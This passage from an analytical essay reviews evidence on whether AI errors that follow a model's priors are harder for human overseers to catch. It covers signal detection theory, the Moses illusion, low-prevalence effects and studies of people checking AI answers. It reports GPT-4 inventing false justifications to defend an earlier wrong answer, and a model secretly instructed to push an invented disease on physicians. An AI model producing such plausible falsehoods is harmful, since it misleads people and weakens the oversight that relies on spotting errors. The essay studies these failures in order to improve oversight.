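| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
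| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |

In most settings, for more than half the errors, the model had given both relevant facts correctly when asked directly. These figures somewhat overstate what the models knew, because blind guessing would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' full profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.38%. So the models could compare the candidates but often failed to recall and apply the deciding fact when given only the names. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

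In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report similar failures on ordinary trivia questions in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first found questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it answer wrongly. The model gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty, and those errors recurred more consistently across prompts than other errors. Changing the model's internal activations corrected more errors when the model had shown that it knew the answer than when it hadn't, which supports the distinction between failing to use a fact and lacking it.

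The scientist questions are weaker evidence for clustering. Each has only two options, so all wrong answers to a question are necessarily the same. Hu and colleagues also did not measure the theorem's central quantity, which is how often the competing associations occur in training text. They did test a simpler possibility, that models prefer the more famous name, and found evidence against it. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.30% of the questions, but every model setting erred less often on those questions. Claude's error rate at low thinking, for example, was 17.40% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.19% otherwise.

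A likely reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. In all eight settings, when a model got only one of the two yes-or-no questions right, it chose the wrong scientist more often if it had missed the fact that ruled that scientist out. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is instead a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role. That may be right, but it is harder to test because it doesn't predict which candidate a model will wrongly favor.

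The second part of TrapQA does specify the tempting answer. It has 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash, many built from data on which words people associate with each other. In one, a tester is waiting to check a trailer's brake battery, and the user asks whether to tow the trailer over or walk there without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the tempting wrong action in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning in 36.4%. Each question contained everything needed for the right answer, so these errors show that the prior can override evidence in frontier models, though it usually did not on these questions.

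Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended fabrication caused by missing knowledge, which is the case that matters most for the strong claim. Testing that case requires questions with many possible wrong answers and repeated runs.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. When a language model writes code, it sometimes calls for a package that does not exist. The number of possible names is practically unlimited, so two names invented at random would almost never match.

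Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took 500 prompts that had led a model to invent a package name and ran each one ten more times. They found that 43% of the names came back in all ten runs, whereas random names would hardly ever have come back at all. Another 39% never came back, and relatively few came back in only some of the runs.

This split suggests that the same models, doing the same task, make both tightly clustered and widely scattered errors. A name that a model gives with a probability of 0.9 would appear in all ten runs only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the names that always came back must mostly have had probabilities close to 1, given the prompt. The names that never came back were probably unlikely ones that happened to come up once.

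The clustered package names are harder to explain than "Edison" or a dog with four legs, because a package that doesn't exist can hardly be the usual answer in the training text. Presumably the model has learned how programmers name packages, and a description of the task sometimes leaves one obvious name. In that case, the model's prior can give a high probability to an answer that never appeared in its training text.

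Spracklen and colleagues ran the repetition test on four models from 2024 or earlier, and only for Python. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that 3.63% to 5.02% of the package mentions in code from five 2026 models still referred to packages that did not exist, and all five invented the same 104 names. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the study does not show whether newer models repeat their invented names as often as the older ones did.

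### Errors that the prior does not explain

For arbitrary facts, the evidence so far suggests that wrong answers scatter. The guesses about Kalai's birthday all differed from one another, as did those about the protein STARD10. These are only two examples, but they fit what one would expect from the theorem about singletons.

Other errors come from words in the prompt. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode text in rot-2, the sentence "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" came out as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." The instructions mentioned ciphers and decoding, and related words appeared in the answer. The result is a much less likely sentence than the right one, so an overseer who read it would probably question it.

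Models can also make false statements to support an earlier mistake. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps. One set asked whether a number was prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified their answer. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

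When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong when given them separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The false claims became likely only because they fitted the answer the model had already given. The models had the facts, and their priors did not favour the claims considered alone. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

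Whether a snowballed claim looks plausible depends on what it has to state to support the earlier mistake. Some are easy to catch. A number ending in 3 multiplied by a number ending in 5 gives a number ending in 5, so 13 × 745 cannot be 9677. Others are quite believable. GPT-4 wrote that the New Hampshire senator John P. Hale had studied at the University of Pennsylvania, but named Bowdoin when asked separately.

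The first "Yes" or "No" may come from a prior. The experiment cannot settle this because all the questions in a set had the same correct answer. A habit of answering "No" to questions about primes would look the same as a failure to work out the answer. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Most of the remaining errors still involved snowballing, but from a mistake partway through the reasoning.

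The strong claim is only interesting if the likely answer could be named before looking at the model's output. Otherwise, any error, even 13 × 745, could be said to follow the model's probabilities, since it was a likely continuation of the text so far. The premise would then be true of any language model, whatever it answered.

### Questions with a strong default

The strong claim holds best when a question has a familiar default answer, the case at hand is an exception, and the model makes poor use of the evidence that it is one. Examples include a dog with five legs and a sentence with one odd word. The claim also holds for some invented package names, although nobody could easily have predicted those names. It fails for birthdays and other facts that follow no pattern, where only the weak claim is true. It also fails for errors caused by the prompt's wording or an earlier mistake.

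In everyday use, the share of a model's errors that fall on a default answer depends on the mix of questions. In an invented example, someone asks a model 1,000 questions. For 900 of them, the model always gives a default answer that is right 95% of the time. The other 100 are about birthdays that were not in its training data, so it guesses a date. The first group produces 45 errors, all on the default, and the second produces about 100, scattered over the calendar. Only 31% of the errors therefore fall on a default, even though 90% of the questions have one.

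The experiments on ciphers and pictures cannot show how often the default answer is wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers chose cases where it was wrong. A strong default is usually right in ordinary use, so errors of this kind are rare and people have good reason to accept the default.

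## Why plausible errors are hard for people to see

An overseer who rejects everything a model writes will catch every error. A catch rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers the overseer rejects.

Signal detection theory uses these two rates to separate how well an overseer can tell right answers from wrong ones from how readily the overseer rejects. In the theory, each answer gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and the overseer rejects it when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Wrong answers give more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between them in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. If H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, the standard formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or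 Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer rejects both equally often. A higher c means more reluctance to reject.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to people who oversee AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why both rates matter, although the overseers in its experiment were language models. The models judged restaurant recommendations with the relevant reviews in view and caught over 99% of the planted errors. But as the explanations attached to the recommendations grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations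 that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

### When plausibility stops helping

Plausibility is useful evidence only if right answers look plausible more often than wrong ones do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a plausible-looking answer is wrong are

(odds that any answer is wrong) × P(looks plausible | wrong) / P(looks plausible | right)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the overseer learns nothing from the cue, whatever the cue is. Kim and colleagues argue that a confidently stated wrong answer gives the reader no reason to check it, which is correct if the model sounds equally confident when it is right.

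Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of a model's answers are right and that 95% of the right answers look plausible. The overseer can judge answers only by how plausible they look, and rejects any that look implausible.

| | Random errors | Prior-following errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of errors that look plausible | 10% | 85% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
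| Chance that a plausible-looking answer is wrong | 2.6% | 18.3% |
| d′ | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Of 100 answers, 80 are right, and 76 of those look plausible. If the model makes random errors, 2 of the 20 wrong answers also look plausible, so an overseer who accepts every plausible answer accepts 78, of which 2.6% are wrong (2/78). If the model makes prior-following errors, 17 of the wrong answers look plausible, and 18.3% of the accepted answers are wrong (17/93). Since 20% would be wrong if the overseer accepted everything unread, screening for plausibility barely helps against prior-following errors. It removes 3 wrong answers but also 4 correct ones.

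Being stricter would not help much either. With a d′ of 0.6, an overseer would have to reject about 75% of the correct answers to catch 90% of the errors.

The criterion c rises from 0.18 to 1.34 between the two cases, although the overseer applies the same rule in both. c changes because it is measured from the midpoint between the distributions, and that midpoint moves when wrong answers start to resemble right ones. A higher c therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an overseer has become more trusting.

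### Fewer errors can leave more undetected

A model that guesses the most likely answer will be right more often than one that guesses at random, but it is safer to oversee only if fewer of its errors get past the overseer.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions, each with five possible answers, and neither model knows any of the correct ones. The most likely answer is right on 60 of the questions. The first model always picks the most likely answer and makes 40 errors. If the overseer catches 15% of them, 34 remain. The second model guesses at random and makes 80 errors. If the overseer catches 90% of them, 8 remain. The first model makes half as many errors as the second but leaves about four times as many undetected.

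With the other figures fixed, the favourite leaves more undetected errors than random guessing as long as the overseer catches fewer than 80% of the favourite's errors, since 20% of 40 is 8. But if the favourite were wrong on fewer than about 9 of the 100 questions, it would leave fewer undetected errors than random guessing, even if the overseer caught only 15% of them. The problem is therefore worst when the favourite is fairly likely to be right but far from certain.

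A 90% catch rate for random guesses may also be too high. On the 40 questions where the favourite is wrong, a random guesser will still name it about 8 times. If the overseer catches 15% of those errors and 90% of the other 72, about 14 errors remain instead of 8, which is still well below 34.

The example also assumes that the overseer judges each answer separately and applies the same standards to both models. In practice, someone who found that a model was wrong 80% of the time would probably stop using it.

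The favourite can still be more useful than random guessing. If the overseer accepts 95% of right answers from either model, the favourite yields 57 accepted right answers and 34 accepted wrong ones, while random guessing yields 19 and 8. The favourite therefore adds 38 accepted right answers along with 26 undetected errors. If rejected answers are worth nothing, it is the better choice unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The harm may be below that threshold in a pub quiz but far above it for drug doses.

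### Missing an error despite knowing the fact

The argument's second premise is that people who cannot check an answer use its plausibility as a sign of truth. Experiments on semantic illusions show that people sometimes do this even when they know the relevant fact.

The question about how many animals Moses took on the ark comes from experiments that Erickson and Mattson published in 1981. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, then asked four that contained a wrong name or word. Participants answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, although they knew the facts. In a second experiment, participants judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true or false, and they missed 26.5% of the errors.

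In a third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the wrong name. More people missed the error when the name was closely related in meaning to the right one, and nobody missed it when the name was Nixon. This comes close to testing whether plausibility makes errors harder to see, because the sentences were equally well written and differed in how well the wrong name fitted. Later accounts disagree on how often people missed the related names. Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% again, while Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, lists averages from 13.5% to 35.8% for different kinds of wrong word.

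Other studies in Büttner's summary of two decades of experiments show the same effect of relatedness. Van Oostendorp and de Mul found in 1990 that Dutch participants missed 29% of closely related wrong names and 16% of less related ones. In 2000, Shafto and MacKay reported that participants responded correctly to 67% of questions with a related wrong word and 91% of those with an unrelated one.

Van Oostendorp and Kok created the association themselves by teaching participants, before the test, to pair words from some of the sentences with the wrong names. This raised the share of missed errors from 17% to 32% for less related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones. The learned association had about as much effect as a natural one, which is good evidence that familiarity with the pairing, rather than some other feature of the names, causes people to miss the error.

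The situation can also make an error look plausible. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. Between 26% and 46% noticed that survivors wouldn't be buried when the accident was a plane crash, depending on the wording, compared with 73% to 93% when it was a bicycle crash. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so a question about burial fits what they expect.

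In the studies that varied the wrong word, relatedness changed detection by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points, much less than the 75-point gap between catch rates in the invented example. But the less related words were often still somewhat related, and many participants knew the facts. An overseer who doesn't know the answer would presumably rely more on plausibility.

People may also miss more errors when a sentence emphasizes something else. Brédart and Modolo found that participants missed 9.2% of errors when the sentence emphasized the incorrect word, as in "It was Moses who...", and 34.1% when it emphasized another word. If the same is true of AI output, people should be more likely to question a wrong name when it is a model's whole answer than when it is a detail in a long paragraph.

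Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss these errors because they don't know the facts. In an online study, they gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted by a wrong word. Every question included an option saying that it could not be answered as asked. Participants chose the tempting wrong answer to 54% of the distorted questions. When the researchers counted only the questions for which a participant could supply the relevant fact when asked directly, the figure was 52%.

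They then tested the effect of money on 613 students. Some could win or lose 30 cents on each question, others 15 cents, and the rest nothing. Across two experiments combined, students gave an average of 8.9 tempting wrong answers out of 20 without incentives and 7.8 with the larger ones. The trend was significant in the first experiment but not in the second. With money at stake, students were more cautious and chose "don't know" more often, but they gave no more correct answers overall.

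A common explanation is that people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches. Moses and Noah are both bearded old men in the Bible with stories about water, so people may miss the error when a question puts Moses on the ark, though they would notice Nixon. Reminding people of the facts does not seem to help. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) recounts that Reder and Kusbit had participants study the relevant facts beforehand, which improved their knowledge and speed but not their detection of wrong words.

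Something similar can happen with advice from an AI system. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' final judgements of heart sounds became less accurate as the AI deteriorated. Half of the physicians also gave a first judgement without the AI's help, and the accuracy of those judgements did not decline.

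An error that someone misses can also affect what they say later. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, participants who were asked a direct question gave the wrong name in 13.8% of answers after seeing it in the earlier question, compared with 2.7% after seeing the right name. An overseer who misses a plausible error may therefore be less able to correct it the next time.

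### More suspicion or better discrimination

Kamas and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether people could get better at noticing wrong words, or only become more suspicious of every question. In one experiment, some students answered questions and reported any that were distorted, while others only looked for distortions, which is closer to an overseer's job. Students who only looked for distortions caught 62% of them, against 40% for the others, but they also wrongly flagged 11% of the normal questions, against 5%. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell distorted questions from normal ones, was 1.62, compared with 1.70 for the students who did both tasks, so their higher catch rate came from a lower threshold for calling a question distorted.

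Printing the critical word in capital letters also had a modest effect. Students missed the error 25% of the time when "MOSES" was in capitals, compared with 34% when it was not. They also wrongly flagged more normal questions when those questions contained a capitalised word. One measure of sensitivity rose slightly, but another, d′, did not change significantly.

Asking people beforehand about a difference between the two names, such as which sea Moses parted, worked better. They then missed 30% of the errors, compared with 41% after a question about something Moses and Noah had in common and 42% after an unrelated question. The d′ rose from about 2.45 to 2.95, just short of statistical significance, while another measure of sensitivity rose significantly. The threshold did not change reliably. This fits the earlier point about cues, since the question gave people information that distinguished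 the wrong name from the right one.

These experiments were small, with data from 27 to 52 students in each. Kamas and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 500 students to confirm differences in sensitivity as small as those in their null results, so a warning or a dedicated checking role might still improve discrimination slightly. But a higher catch rate is weak evidence of better discrimination if nobody has measured false alarms. In one experiment in Büttner's table, stressing accuracy over speed cut missed errors from 32.9% to 18.3%, and greater suspicion could have contributed to that result.

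Fluency, the ease with which someone can process a text, may also make readers less suspicious. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach, Song and Schwarz found in 2008 that people fell for the Moses question less often when the text was harder to process. Speckmann and Unkelbach associate that difficulty with a more critical frame of mind. If that explains the result, a model's fluent prose would make people less wary of both random and prior-following errors.

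### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in images of baggage. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

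In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is well established, but its size may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

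Some of this shift is reasonable. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold that minimises total mistakes should rise as errors become rarer. At the best threshold, an overseer with a d′ of 2.9, as in the invented example with random errors, catches 84% of errors when 20% of answers are wrong, but only 55% when 2% are wrong. With a d′ of 0.6, an overseer using the best threshold catches about 2% of errors even when 20% of answers are wrong. An overseer who cannot tell right from wrong answers does best to accept nearly everything, but this becomes dangerous when a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

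Guesses that follow the model's priors could therefore be hard to catch when they are wrong. They look more like right answers, and because the model is right more often, the overseer has less reason to be suspicious.

The second effect depends on feedback, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to people reading AI answers. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts in studies where participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people put more borderline cases into a category as it becomes rarer. An overseer who seldom learns which answers were wrong might therefore become less complacent than the laboratory results suggest, or might start rejecting acceptable answers.

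Experience does not remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and attributes it in some circumstances to a habit of pressing the "nothing there" button. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes it to lapses of attention. If that is the main cause, a reviewer whose attention lapses may miss errors that would otherwise be obvious, including random ones.

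Attempts to help people find rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven measures, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only one raised detection. It inserted short periods with many targets and feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success by scattering known targets through the task and following them with feedback, but people improved mainly at finding the kind of target that appeared often in those trials. Planting known errors among a model's answers could have the same weakness, since overseers might learn to spot the planted kind and still miss others.

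*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* reports an experiment closer to AI oversight, in which people searched images for target letters while a mock AI drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. As the boxes became more reliable, participants became faster and more accurate overall, but also more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter.

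## Experiments on people checking AI answers

In experiments, people who check AI output accept many wrong answers, but the reason is less clear. Most of these experiments compare AI advice with no advice, or flawed advice with sound advice. Testing whether people miss plausible errors more often than random ones requires comparing the two kinds of error, and none of the experiments in this section does so cleanly.

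### Questions that people cannot check

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions.

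In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. The other three experiments also scored the answers, and some groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Each cell in the table gives the figure without the AI, then with it. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two columns.

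| Experiment | Declined | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI on request, confidence ratings, no money | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% | 55%, 89% |
| The same, with money | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% | 46%, 81% |
| AI on request, no ratings, no money | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% | 40%, 87% |
| The same, with money | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% | 32%, 76% |
| AI answer always shown, no money | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% | 38%, 92% |
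| The same, with money | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% | 34%, 79% |

Across the three experiments without money at stake, AI advice lowered the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one. With money at stake (fourth row), people asked for advice a little less often, on 4.53 of the six questions on average compared with 5.27. By the payment rule, they still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without the AI lost about 3 cents.

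Access to the AI also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake. Little of that gap is due to the people who declined to answer. Even if they had all rated their confidence at zero, the average among those who answered without the AI would have been only about 36.

AI advice may have made people more confident without changing how confident they needed to be before answering. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest instead that a fluent answer lowers that threshold, but their confidence figures fit the simpler account. Under the payment rule, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, which is the scoring rule from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a threshold of 0.5. With money at stake, people with the AI had an average confidence of 73.5. If that number is roughly a probability, they were right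 to answer, given what they believed. People without the AI answered too readily, attempting 79% of the questions with an average confidence of 37.7. These are only averages, and people may not use a confidence scale as a probability scale. But if this account is right, telling overseers to be more cautious will not help much, because they don't feel unsure.

The same paper describes experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied whether an AI's advice was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

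None of this evidence isolates the effect of plausibility. Nobody in the film experiments received an unlikely wrong answer for comparison, and for some of the questions it is hard to see what one would be. A football team's colour, like a birthday or other arbitrary fact, could be almost anything, so a random colour might have fooled as many people as the model's answer did.

### Training in AI and knowledge of the subject

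The film questions were trivia that few participants could have known. Doctors at least know something about the cases they judge.

NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group got error-free suggestions, while the other got suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with error-free suggestions and 14 percentage points lower with flawed ones. Their top diagnosis was also correct less often with flawed suggestions, by 18.3 points.

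AI-Rx presents the 14 points as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had the AI. The gap combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice, and the two can't be separated without a group that worked alone. For example, the gap would also be 14 points if sound advice raised scores by 7 points and flawed advice lowered them by 7. The gap is also an average that includes physicians who never consulted the AI. If the advice affected only the 70% who did, the gap among them would be about 20 points (14/0.7).

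The newsletter also concludes that education doesn't solve the problem. Wrong AI answers still did considerable harm after participants had completed 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, classifies the problem as automation bias. That may be correct, but no physicians in the trial received the same mistakes from a human colleague, or received absurd mistakes. The result would look much the same if the physicians had judged the suggestions on their merits and found the mistakes believable.

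*AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, by the Japanese technology columnist 山下 (2026), describes an experiment from Lille in which Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues asked 41 physicians to diagnose brain scans with help from a language model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to propose "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease they had made up, as the most likely diagnosis. Eighteen physicians (44%) put it on their own list of possible diagnoses.

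All 18 were among the 26 physicians with at most six months of training in neuroradiology. None of the 15 with more training listed the disease. The difference between 69% (18 of 26) and zero is too large to put down to chance, but the true rate among experienced physicians may not be zero. If it were 10%, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of the 15 listed the disease (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

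No physician can remember a fact that contradicts a disease that doesn't exist, so the only warning is the unfamiliar name. Experience would make that warning more informative, because a trainee finds many real diseases unfamiliar too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a trainee has never heard of 40% of the real rare diseases that might come up, a specialist has never heard of 2%, and neither has heard of an invented one. An unfamiliar name should then multiply the odds that the disease is invented by 1/0.4 = 2.5 for the trainee and by 1/0.02 = 50 for the specialist. The name also looks right because, like the names of the invented software packages, it follows the naming habits of its field.

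According to 山下, 15 of the 18 physicians who listed the invented disease ranked it second or third, behind the correct diagnosis. Their median confidence in it was 37%, against 80% for their first choice, so "accepted" is a bit strong for what they did. The AI's help also raised diagnostic accuracy across all 41 physicians from 52% to 61%, and those who listed the invented disease gained as much as those who rejected it.

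### When the evidence is within reach

People do much better when they have just seen what the AI is describing. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people while they checked descriptions of photographs written by a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Participants saw a photograph for six seconds, then read one sentence about it, shown word by word, and said whether the two matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained an error. On average, participants judged 84.29% correctly.

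They recognised 91% of the errors about how objects were related, 89% of those about which objects were present and 86% of those about attributes such as number or state. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think the type of error mattered.

All three of those figures are above the overall 84.29%, so people must have done worse on the correct sentences. Weighting the three types by how many errors of each the researchers used gives a catch rate of about 88%. People then accepted only about 80% of the correct sentences, a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which gives a d′ of about 2. They distinguished errors from correct sentences fairly well, but an overseer who rejected a fifth of an AI's correct work would waste a lot of good work.

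This is the best evidence in the set against a strong form of the argument. The researchers used GPT-4 to check that none of the sentences conflicted with common sense, so false ones should have been hard to spot from the text alone. People still caught most of the errors because they could compare each sentence with the photograph. An error's plausibility matters much less when people have the evidence and look at it.

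However, the conditions made errors easier to catch. The researchers chose sentences that clearly contained an error, the photograph was fresh in the participants' memory, and half of the sentences were wrong. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and a working AI system is usually wrong much less than half the time.

In the recordings, wrong words that participants caught evoked larger responses, about 100 and 200 milliseconds after they appeared, than either correct words or wrong words that participants missed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed errors never triggered the usual checking process. The recordings can't show whether those errors were more believable, because a participant whose attention had briefly wandered might produce the same pattern.

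Available evidence is less useful if the overseer first has to work out where to look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python each worked on six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks, and in the remaining two it had a visible defect, which failed them. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

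They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but a comment told them what had gone wrong, and they could not hand in the work until the checks passed. The contrast therefore shows that a specific warning works, but not whether plausibility affects detection.

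In 65 of the 71 cases involving silent defects in the code, participants went beyond the mandatory check. In 23 cases, they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 cases, about half of the total, and in 5 of those they didn't realise what it showed.

One task involved adding up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A test with a cancelled charge would pass, but a test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would return 50 instead of 0. The participant had to suspect refunds in particular to run the second test, and nothing about the code's appearance gave any reason to.

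Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only 1 of 12 fixed a defect in another task, where the code merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped. The same agent supplied both programs and both passed their checks, so trust in the agent or in the checks can hardly explain a range from 8% to 75%. The difference must come from the errors themselves. It may depend on how reasonable each error looked or on how likely an ordinary test was to expose it. Dissanayake and colleagues did not have anyone rate the defects for plausibility, and with only 12 people per task, the individual percentages are rough.

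Knowing the subject helped here too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Together with the Lille result, this suggests that overseers need to know the subject more than they need to know about AI, though neither study randomly assigned expertise.

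Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't show that slower checking would have caught more. The researchers also don't report how often people "repaired" code that was already correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Visible failures may also help people catch silent ones for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds up, people may miss more errors from a model that makes only believable mistakes, because they see few obvious failures that would put them on guard.

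### Errors that people remember noticing

When asked about their own experience, people tend to describe AI errors as easy to recognise. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online in German-speaking countries. Of those who used language models, 68% had come across hallucinations. In that group, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign, and another 5% relied on intuition and common sense.

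These answers can describe only the errors that people noticed. Suppose a model makes 50 crude errors and 50 convincing ones, and its user notices 80% of the crude errors and 10% of the convincing ones. The user then remembers 40 crude errors and 5 convincing ones, so nearly nine in ten of the remembered errors are crude. The user will reasonably conclude that AI errors look crude, and will feel safe with convincing answers.

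About 14% of respondents were unsure whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and one wrote that they hadn't noticed any but "can't rule out being affected". Others lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. One said they now felt insecure about every answer an AI had ever given them.

The same problem affects any estimate of error rates that relies on users' complaints or corrections. A developer who sees mostly crude errors in the complaints can't conclude that the model makes mostly crude errors. To find out, someone has to check a random sample of answers, including those nobody questioned, against an independent source. The laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researchers know in advance which answers are wrong.

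### Plausibility, fluency, confidence and trust in machines

These results have four possible explanations: people may let errors through because the content is believable, the wording is smooth, or the AI sounds sure, or because they trust machines. The explanations lead to different predictions, and existing experiments can partly distinguish between them.

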